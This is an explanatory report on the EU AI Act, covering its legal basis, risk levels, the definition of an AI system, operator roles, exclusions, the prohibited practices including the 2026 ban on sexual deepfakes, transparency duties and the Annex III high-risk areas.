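# The EU AI Act as a horizontal legal framework for trustworthy AI: scope, status and open questions

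## What the AI Act is and how it became law

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) first amended it in July 2026. Eight of its nine bans have applied since February 2025 and the ninth since 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Its duties for general-purpose models and most of its other provisions also apply now, while the main requirements for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

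The Act has 113 articles in 13 chapters. Most of them concern AI systems, meaning working applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many systems. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a firm that sells recruitment software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to rank applicants is a deployer.

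### Why a law on AI rests on the single market

The AI Act is a regulation, one of the two main forms of EU law. A regulation binds people and companies directly, with the same text in all 27 member states, whereas a directive sets goals and leaves each state to write its own law to reach them. A provider in Lisbon therefore has the same duties under the Act as one in Helsinki, although national authorities do much of the enforcing.

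The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to, and they give it no general power over AI or fundamental rights. The legislators therefore relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. They gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). AI systems cross borders easily, and some member states had already begun to explore national rules. If those rules diverged, companies would face different laws in each country, which would fragment the market. For the same reason, a member state may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it.

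Article 114 TFEU was not a sufficient legal basis for a few of the Act's rules. Some limits on police use of AI, for instance on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features), are rules about personal data, so the legislators added Article 16 TFEU, which gives the EU power over data protection. The amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites only Article 114.

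The AI Act resembles EU rules on goods because it shares their usual legal basis, Article 114. Many of its duties arise when somebody places a system on the market or puts it into service. The Act aims for both the free movement of AI products and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and these aims can conflict. A government that finds the protection too weak has little room to go further alone, but it can still apply national laws, such as labour law and laws protecting minors, that are not specific to AI and pursue other legitimate aims.

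### Horizontal and risk-based

The AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that it applies the same rules across sectors, whereas a sectoral law covers one industry or product type, such as medical devices or machinery. An AI component of a surgical robot and a bank's credit-scoring program can therefore fall under the same requirements. The Commission (the EU's executive, which drafts its laws) chose this design in 2021 after comparing it with sectoral options.

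The AI Act is horizontal, but other laws still apply to AI. The legislators described it as "complementary" to existing law on data protection, consumer protection, employment and product safety, so a company selling an AI-based medical device must also comply with the medical device rules.

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The next covers high-risk uses, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems,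 which the Commission considers to be most AI, have almost no duties under the Act.

The AI Act treats risk more as a legal category than as a measurement. Legislators decided largely in advance which products and uses count as high-risk and listed them, with some exceptions. This makes the law easier to apply, since nobody has to estimate the danger of each system from scratch, but it also means that a carefully designed recruitment tool and a carelessly designed one start in the same class. General-purpose models do not fit into these classes. The Act regulates them by their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service puts it, because their eventual uses are open.

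### The product-safety method behind the Act

For high-risk systems, the EU reused a method it already used for toys, lifts and gas appliances. EU product laws once contained every technical specification. Legislators had to amend the whole law whenever the technology changed, according to the *FAQs Support document for the NLF* by the industry association Orgalim. In 1985 the EU switched to the New Approach, which confined the law to "essential requirements" and left the details to European standards. SIQ's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) gives a short history. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 consolidated this approach. It now consists of a regulation on accreditation (the vetting of the bodies that check products), a decision with model clauses for future product laws, and a 2019 regulation on market surveillance.

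For a gas boiler, for example, the law sets the essential requirement in general terms: leaking gas must not endanger anyone. A harmonised standard gives the details, such as how much gas may escape at what test pressure. European standards organisations write the standard at the Commission's request, with industry doing much of the drafting. Manufacturers do not have to follow it. But once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, boilers that follow it have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the corresponding legal requirement unless there is evidence to the contrary.

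The next step is the conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer may carry it out alone for many products, but riskier ones require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The manufacturer also draws up a declaration of conformity, which the Council of the EU describes as a statement that the manufacturer has demonstrated compliance with the essential requirements. It then puts the CE marking on the boiler. The marking is the manufacturer's own claim, not approval by a public authority, and it allows the product to be sold throughout the EU. The last step is market surveillance, in which national authorities inspect products on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

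Recruitment software goes through the same steps as the boiler, in the same order. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard is meant to turn that into something a provider can test. The provider then assesses the system alone or has it assessed, declares conformity and applies the CE marking. The authorities can check afterwards. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* therefore lists the AI Act among 30 product laws, alongside those on toys and lifts.

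Using technical standards suits a fast-moving technology because a standards committee can revise a test method without reopening the law. But the AI Act applies this method, which was built around product safety, to fundamental rights as well. Engineers can agree on how large a gas leak is tolerable, whereas how far a recruitment tool's error rates may differ between men and women is partly a political question.

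*European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that consumer groups and employers both have doubts about leaving such questions to standards committees. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants to replace the current system with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission that could assess standards against fundamental rights. The employers' federation BusinessEurope prefers to keep the system but wants an early check on draft laws, partly to stop legislators from delegating political issues to standards committees. Both were commenting on product law in general, but their concerns apply especially clearly to the AI Act.

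Another weakness is that the framework concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market. Ashton raises this problem for repaired and recycled goods, which might need a new check later. The same problem arises more often with AI systems that keep learning in use or that their providers update every month. In its 2022 evaluation, the Commission found the framework effective and efficient but was less sure that parts of it still suited digital products and complex supply chains. The evaluation relied heavily on stakeholder consultations, so its positive findings are weaker evidence than they appear. As of June 2026, the Commission planned to propose a revision later in the year.

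Market surveillance is limited even for ordinary goods. According to figures Ashton cites, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, but the Commission considers this insufficient. This matters for the AI Act because, where providers assess their own systems, an inspection after sale may be the first outside check.

### What "trustworthy" means

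One of the Act's purposes is to promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI. The phrase comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel that the European Commission set up in 2018 (Digital Watch, *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*). The group circulated draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarizes that text.

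The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, meaning that it complies with the law, respects ethical principles and values, and works reliably, both technically and in its social setting. A system can meet one of these conditions but not another, as when a lawful system treats people unfairly or a well-intentioned one breaks down. The group then named seven requirements for trustworthy AI and, in July 2020, published a self-assessment checklist that it had revised after a trial with companies and other users.

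None of this was legally binding. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Critics of the voluntary approach use the term "ethics washing" for companies professing good principles to avoid regulation. The Act turned much, but not all, of the 2019 list into law.

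| Requirement in 2019 | Legal duty in the AI Act? | What the duty is, or what remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Yes, for high-risk systems | People must be able to oversee the system effectively (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Yes, for high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | In part | Quality rules for the data behind high-risk systems (Article 10); privacy itself remains with data protection law |
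| Transparency | Yes, for high-risk and certain other systems | Instructions for deployers (Article 13); notice to people who deal with a chatbot or see a deepfake (Article 50) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | In part | Providers of high-risk systems must look for and correct harmful bias (Article 10); diverse design teams remain voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly no | Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
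| Accountability | In part | Documentation, logs and quality management for high-risk systems (Articles 11, 12 and 17); compensation for damage comes from other laws |

The Act is weakest on the environment. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but for AI systems in general, it mentions sustainability only as a possible subject for voluntary codes (Article 95).

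The bigger change is that the Act makes most of the corresponding duties binding only for high-risk systems, whereas the expert group addressed its seven requirements to AI systems in general. For other systems, the legislators wrote in *Recital 165* that providers "should be encouraged" to adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements voluntarily. A company can therefore legally sell a low-risk system that does not meet the 2019 definition of trustworthy AI. In the recitals, the legislators also renamed the expert group's "key requirements" as "non-binding ethical principles".

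### From the White Paper to the Official Journal

The Commission turned from guidelines to legislation in February 2020, when it published a White Paper setting out policy options for consultation. The paper suggested binding rules for high-risk AI. An application would generally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sensitive sector, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was likely to create significant risks. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector. In October 2020, the heads of state and government called for the EU to be a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI, and Parliament asked the Commission for a legal framework on the ethics of AI.

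The Commission published its draft (the 2021 proposal) in April 2021. The draft replaced the double test with two routes to high-risk status, one through products that already had their own safety laws and one through a list of sensitive uses. Both routes remain in the Act. Almost everything in the draft depended on a system's intended purpose. The same image-recognition technique could be free of duties in a photo album, high-risk in a border check and illegal in some kinds of police surveillance.

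That logic did not fit large language models, which have no single intended purpose. It was hard to say how to classify such a model, or whether responsibility lay with the company that trained it or the much smaller one that built a recruitment tool on top of it. The problem became hard to ignore when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council adopted its position, which narrowed the definition of AI and would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow in a later Commission act. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It went further on models, proposing separate duties for the developers of what it called foundation models, and it wanted broader bans on biometric surveillance and emotion recognition.

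Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. According to the chronology in European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, a little over three years after the Commission's draft.

The main addition to the 2021 proposal was the chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model has duties in areas such as documentation and copyright, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models have further duties on safety and security. This departed from the original design because these duties apply to a model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

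The final text also replaced the Commission's definition of AI, which relied on a list of programming techniques, with one based on a system's capability to infer, from the inputs it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The number of banned practices rose from four to eight. Some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, were also given a duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the resolution of 13 March, shows additions to the Commission's text in bold italics, so readers can trace the changes line by line.

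In July 2026 the European Union's legislators adopted the first amendment to the AI Act, after late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, narrowed the definition of a safety component and added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

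## Which systems, companies and activities the Act covers

Most of the AI Act applies to software only if it counts as an AI system, so a company has to settle that question before it looks at the risk levels. The definition in Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's work and has applied since February 2025. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that month and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

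### What counts as an AI system

The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little.

| Wording in Article 3(1) | What it means | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Runs on hardware and software of any kind, even quantum or biological computers | No software |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Can produce an output that no human specified exactly, even if a person typed in the input | Only fully manual systems |
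| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | May go on learning while in use | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that a developer coded, or goals that follow from its training data or behaviour | Very little |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Derives a model, algorithm or conclusion from data or encoded knowledge | Software that only carries out rules written by people |
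| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Produces outputs such as a forecast, a text, a suggested hire or a refused loan | Little, since ordinary software also makes predictions |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Moves a robot arm, for example, or changes a flow of data | Very little |

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) follows the legal scholar Philipp Hacker in treating inference as the decisive feature of the Act's definition of an AI system, since conventional software can meet the other conditions. Computer scientists usually use the word to mean running a finished model on new data. In the Act, it also covers the building phase, when a system derives its model from data or works from knowledge that experts have encoded.

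A spam filter is clearly an AI system. Its developers train it on emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and it applies the patterns it learns to new messages. A database search that lists everyone who bought a certain product last month is clearly not an AI system, because a person wrote the rule it follows.

Between these examples the boundary is harder to see. A program can count as AI without learning from data. The guidelines include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply doctors' encoded knowledge to a patient's symptoms. But recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and an expert system's rules also come from people. The guidelines also list search methods among AI techniques, yet exclude a chess program that uses a classic search method because it applies predefined rules.

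### Whether a credit scorecard is AI

The most important disputed case is the credit scorecard. In an example from Poretschkin and Naeven, a loan applicant gets 8 points for never having paid one to two months late, but loses 13 for one delay and 29 for two or more. Income adds or subtracts up to 5 points. Banks often calculate these points with logistic regression, an old statistical method that uses past loans to estimate how each factor affects the chance of default. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk, but the high-risk duties apply only to AI systems. If logistic regression is not AI, many banks could keep their scoring outside the Act.

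Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute about this between the Commission's own departments delayed the guidelines. The resulting paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It is unclear whether this excludes regression itself or only tools that make it faster. The legal blog Data Protection Report said in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that excluding regression could take many credit and insurance systems out of the Act, but warned that authorities and courts might not follow the guidelines.

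The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the exclusion narrowly in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). In its view, regression is exempt when it helps a computer work more efficiently, but not when it informs decisions about people. ICCL also found that the guidelines contradict recital 12. According to the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe models that can infer without going beyond it. The guidelines also treat many years of use as one sign that a system does only basic processing. ICCL called this reasoning "bizarre", and a method's age indeed has no bearing on how it affects a loan applicant.

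Poretschkin and Naeven tried to make the question more precise by ranking systems according to how far data shape them:

- Level 0: people write every rule.
- Level 1: people fix the form of the calculation and data only set the numbers, as in ordinary logistic regression.
- Level 2: data also select among options that people have listed, such as which facts about an applicant to use.
- Level 3: data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
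- Level 4: data determine even the features that the system works with, as in a neural network.

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, the legal threshold is above level 1, and it is uncertain whether level 2 meets it. If fitting numbers to data already counts as deriving a model, level 1 is enough. Regression is also only one step in building a scorecard. Either an algorithm or an analyst may have chosen the income bands, and which one did affects how much the system infers. Two scorecards with identical points could therefore differ in legal status.

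The text of the Act supports treating credit scorecards as AI systems. Recital 12 covers techniques that learn from data, and a regression's coefficients are estimated from data. Listing credit scoring in Annex III would also achieve much less if such a common method were exempt. The drafting history does little to settle the question. A Council draft named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, but the final text names no individual methods. The legislators may have changed their minds about regression, or they may have wanted a definition that would not go out of date.

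The argument continued in 2026, when the Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The digital rights group CDT Europe opposed suggestions to exempt regression from Annex III, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The group argued that simple models can still seriously affect people's rights in credit, insurance and welfare.

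Scholars found the definition of an AI system in the 2021 proposal too broad, because its list of techniques included general statistical methods and would have covered much conventional software. Critics of the final version mainly complain that it is vague. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems under the Act, found that users often had difficulty telling whether a system met the definition. The data predate the guidelines, so they don't show whether the guidelines helped. In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters doubted that they did and thought they left a large grey area.

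Linklaters also gave the best reply to this criticism. In the fuller version that Conventus Law republished, the firm describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep". It argues that the Act's main duties concern a few narrow uses, and that the technology behind those will often clearly be AI. For most other AI systems, providers and deployers need do little more than support their staff's AI literacy. This reply works for a photo filter, whose legal status hardly matters, but not for credit scoring, which is heavily regulated and often runs on simple technology.

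### Who has duties under the Act

The Act places duties on six kinds of "operators". According to RTR, the Austrian telecoms and broadcasting regulator, the legislators modelled these roles largely on EU product law. The two main roles are the provider and the deployer. In the European Commission's example, the provider is the developer of a CV-screening tool and the deployer is a bank that uses it.

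The other roles matter mostly when several companies are involved in supplying a system. Suppose the CV-screening tool comes from a Canadian company, which remains the provider. A Dutch firm that first places the tool on the EU market under the Canadian company's name is the importer. A French reseller that then supplies it to customers is a distributor, even if it charges nothing, as long as it acts commercially. The Canadian company may also have an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that has agreed in writing to carry out the provider's obligations on its behalf.

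The sixth role is the product manufacturer, who sells an AI system together with a product under the manufacturer's own name. If the system is a high-risk safety component of a product under Annex I, Section A, the manufacturer counts as its provider. A lift maker that buys such a component from a software company therefore cannot leave the provider's duties to that company. According to a recital published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, one firm can have several roles at once and must then meet the duties of each. For instance, a bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider and deployer.

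### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding, modifying or repurposing it after it is sold.

The simplest way for a company to take on a provider's duties is to rebrand another company's AI system. A staffing agency that puts its name on a CV-ranking tool takes on these duties, although its contract with the developer may allocate them differently.

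The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. An employer that retrains the CV-ranking tool on its own past hiring decisions may well have substantially modified it.

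Repurposing an AI system can make it high-risk. For example, if a university buys a chatbot to answer questions about term dates and later sets it up to mark exams, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it.

The boundaries matter because AI systems change often. The Brussels think tank CERRE argues in *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act* that the AI Office should publish practical criteria and examples, so that new duties follow real changes in risk and not minor technical adjustments. In mid-2026, the AI Office was still working on guidelines about modifications and responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

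Once somebody else becomes the provider, the first provider loses that status for the specific system. It must still cooperate closely, because the new provider has to prove that a system built by another company complies. The European Union's 2026 amendment spelled out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
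- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties do not override the protection of trade secrets. They also have a large exception, because a first provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exception makes sense only for repurposing, since a CV-ranking tool is normally high-risk from the start. But repurposing is where the new provider may need the most help, because the first provider did not design or document the system for the new use. The university in the example could have to prove that a chatbot complies without being able to inspect it.

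### Companies outside the EU

The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service or on the market in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if their system's output is used in the EU, according to *Article 2*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the amended article.

The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. The legislators added this rule to prevent companies from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. For example, a Spanish retailer might send job applications to a recruitment firm in India, which uses AI software to produce a ranked shortlist. The software runs only in India and nobody has sold it in the EU, but the retailer uses the ranking in Spain. The Act therefore applies to the Indian firm as a deployer and to the software's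 Indian developer as a provider.

The rule's reach is less certain. Article 2 covers output that people use in the EU, whereas recital 22, in the text published by the Council of the EU, refers to output "intended to be used" there. If the Indian developer had only local customers in mind and did not know about the Spanish contract, the article's wording would cover the developer, but the recital's might not. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, so the developer cannot rely on the narrower wording.

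### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 also sets out where the Act does not apply, or applies only in part. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Annex I, Section B, such as aircraft and machinery. The article also allows member states to keep or introduce rules that better protect workers when employers use AI, which is an exception to the general bar on stricter national rules.

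The broadest exclusion is for military, defence and national security purposes. It applies to public bodies and private companies, but only if the purpose is "exclusively" one of these. The legislators reasoned that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. If police borrow an army's image-recognition system to look for suspects, the Act applies to that use and the police must ensure that the system complies.

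The Act covers public security but not national security. According to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, the two are hard to separate in practice, and the Act does not take enough account of this. In counter-terrorism, for example, an intelligence service and a police force may run the same software on the same suspects. Safeguards could then depend on which agency is in charge.

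A narrower exclusion covers non-EU public authorities and international organisations that use AI in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. Legislators included it to preserve existing arrangements for exchanging evidence. It applies only if the country or organisation provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights, but the article does not define "adequate".

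To protect freedom of science, the Act exempts systems and models that developers built specifically for research and that have scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". A general chatbot does not become exempt just because a laboratory uses it to analyse data. The exemption is not limited to universities, so a company's research department can also invoke it. Article 3 does not define "scientific research", and it may be hard to say where a company's research ends and product development begins.

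The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This exclusion is intended to let developers experiment without first meeting requirements meant for finished products. Other EU law still applies, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has separate rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the option of real-world testing outside regulatory sandboxes (controlled test environments supervised by an authority) from Annex III systems to AI in Annex I products.

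The main difficulty is deciding when testing ends. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system for its intended purpose, even without a sale. An employer can develop a recruitment program using old applications without falling under the Act, but once it uses the program to choose among real applicants, it has put the program into service. It is disputed whether the exclusion covers an AI laboratory that runs powerful models internally for months before release.

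Private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The recitals give no explicit reason for this, but requiring people to keep compliance records for a holiday-planning chatbot would be hard to justify. The company behind the chatbot still has its duties as a provider.

The exclusion also limits what the Act can do about harm between individuals. The ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, added in 2026, applies to use by a "deployer", and the definition of that term excludes personal use. On this wording, the ban does not cover someone who makes such an image of an acquaintance for private reasons. The provider of the software may still have broken the ban, and the individual may have committed a crime under national law.

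The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans or the transparency duties. The recitals justify special treatment for open-source software by its contribution to research, innovation and growth. But the exemption relieves open-source developers of very little, because the Act imposes almost no duties on other low-risk systems either.

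A separate exception for open-source suppliers has more practical effect. The provider of a high-risk system must normally have a written agreement with its component suppliers, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish tools or components under an open-source licence do not have to sign one, unless they supply a general-purpose model. This protects volunteers from doing compliance work for companies that use their code for free. However, a small recruitment company that builds on such code is still responsible for the whole system and has no right under this rule to its suppliers' help.

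## How the Act sorts AI uses by risk

The provider and deployers of a system within the Act's scope have to work out which risk levels apply to its use. The levels can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also make clear to them that they are dealing with a machine.

### The eight original bans

Two of the eight original bans in Article 5 cover AI that manipulates or deceives people and AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. Both apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is likely to. Two more cover social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, and the use of AI to predict from a profile or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime.

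The other four bans concern faces, voices and other bodily features:

- scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras, without a specific target, to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (elsewhere, for instance on a shop's customers, it is high-risk)
- sorting people by bodily features to deduce their race, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits
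- live recognition of people by police in public places.

The police ban has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, and locating suspects of serious crimes listed in the Act. Systems that avoid a ban through an exception are still regulated, and most are high-risk, as the European Commission explains in its draft guidelines on classification.

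Many of these limits depend on what counts as biometric data. In the Commission's examples, a camera system that recognises a fugitive's walk uses biometric data, but one that follows a person by their red scarf does not. Software that infers emotions from how someone types also uses biometric data, while software that analyses the words does not. On this reading, an employer may not infer stress from employees' keystrokes, but the ban does not stop it from looking for stress in the wording of their emails. Data protection and labour law may still prevent this.

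### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material

The 2026 amendment added two points to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, even if it is wholly synthetic. Guides count Article 5's bans differently, though this has no legal effect. The European Commission's public guide counts the two points as one practice, for a total of nine bans, while AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes them as separate prohibitions, for a total of ten.

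A "nudification" app, which turns photos of clothed people into nudes, is an easy case because producing such images is its purpose. General image generators are harder, since almost any capable one could make them. The provider of a system that is not meant for such output breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

- The output is reasonably foreseeable, and users can reproduce it.
- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
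- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider has seen or heard about.

Suppose a general image generator turns a photo of a colleague into a nude image whenever a user types a plain request. The first two conditions hold, so the provider needs safeguards. The recitals mention training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. The provider has to respond if users then discover a wording that gets past the filter. But if users have to download the model and retrain it extensively to get such images, the provider has a good argument that this is a significant technical modification.

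It is less clear how well the safeguards must work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, while the recitals also accept state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. No filter stops every attempt, so a court that applied the article's wording strictly could find many general image generators illegal. The recitals' softer wording makes that unlikely, but it leaves the acceptable number of failures open to dispute.

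Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. An advertising agency may use a generator with poor safeguards to make ordinary adverts, and does not breach the ban if the generator accidentally produces a nude. The ban on intimate images also leaves out cartoonish depictions, medical uses and edits that do not increase exposure, such as changing the contrast of an existing picture. An app for making intimate images with consent remains legal, but needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The ban on abuse material has an exception for people with a defence under national law, such as police investigating crimes or testers checking a system's safeguards.

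Enforcement has started slowly. Research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline. Together the ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools, and fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover. It is too early to tell whether the ban will work. But the complicated legal test for general image generators does not explain why these sites were still available, because they are an easy case under the law.

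### Transparency duties

Article 50 deals mainly with the risk that people do not know when AI is involved. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, lists four duties, which have applied since August 2026.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious from the context |
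| Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | The system only assists with standard editing |
| Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | Certain lawful uses against crime |
| Deployers of deepfakes, or of AI-written text published to inform people on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | For text, a person has reviewed it and somebody has editorial responsibility |

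The provider's machine-readable mark lets a platform detect a synthetic video automatically, while the deployer's visible label informs viewers, who may not notice the mark. A person who makes a deepfake for purely private reasons is not a deployer and does not have to add a label, which leaves only the provider's mark, if it survives copying and editing. The code of practice on labelling therefore generally requires several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines for failing to mark output can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

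The Commission published its final, non-binding guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026. According to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, by the law firm William Fry, they also cover how AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, identify themselves. This matters when an agent deals with someone other than its user. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers has not chosen to use AI and may mistake the agent for a human.

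### Minimal-risk systems

Spam filters, video games and most other AI systems belong to the lowest level, which the European Parliamentary Research Service labels "not regulated" in its diagram of the Act. The only duty at this level concerns AI literacy, and the 2026 amendment weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

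### The eight areas of Annex III

Besides the route through regulated products, a system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. The list has eight areas.

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
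| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment, decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, some task allocation, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Predicting who may become a victim or reoffend, lie detectors, evaluating evidence, profiling in investigations |
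| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment, asylum and visa applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections or voting |

Within an area such as education, only the specific uses the Act lists are high-risk, so a school's timetable program is not high-risk just because a school uses it. High-risk status does not make a use lawful. A police force that meets every requirement of the Act still needs a legal basis in other EU or national law to use its system.

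The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. In early December the draft still seemed to be the latest version. The draft is not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers it a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which national authorities are also expected to follow.

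In the draft, small differences between systems can determine whether they are high-risk. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not on the high-risk list. If the gate also searches a criminal database for that face, it becomes high-risk because it performs remote identification. Software that withholds delivery slots from couriers who respond slowly is high-risk because it allocates work based on their behaviour, while software that assigns deliveries only by location and availability is not.

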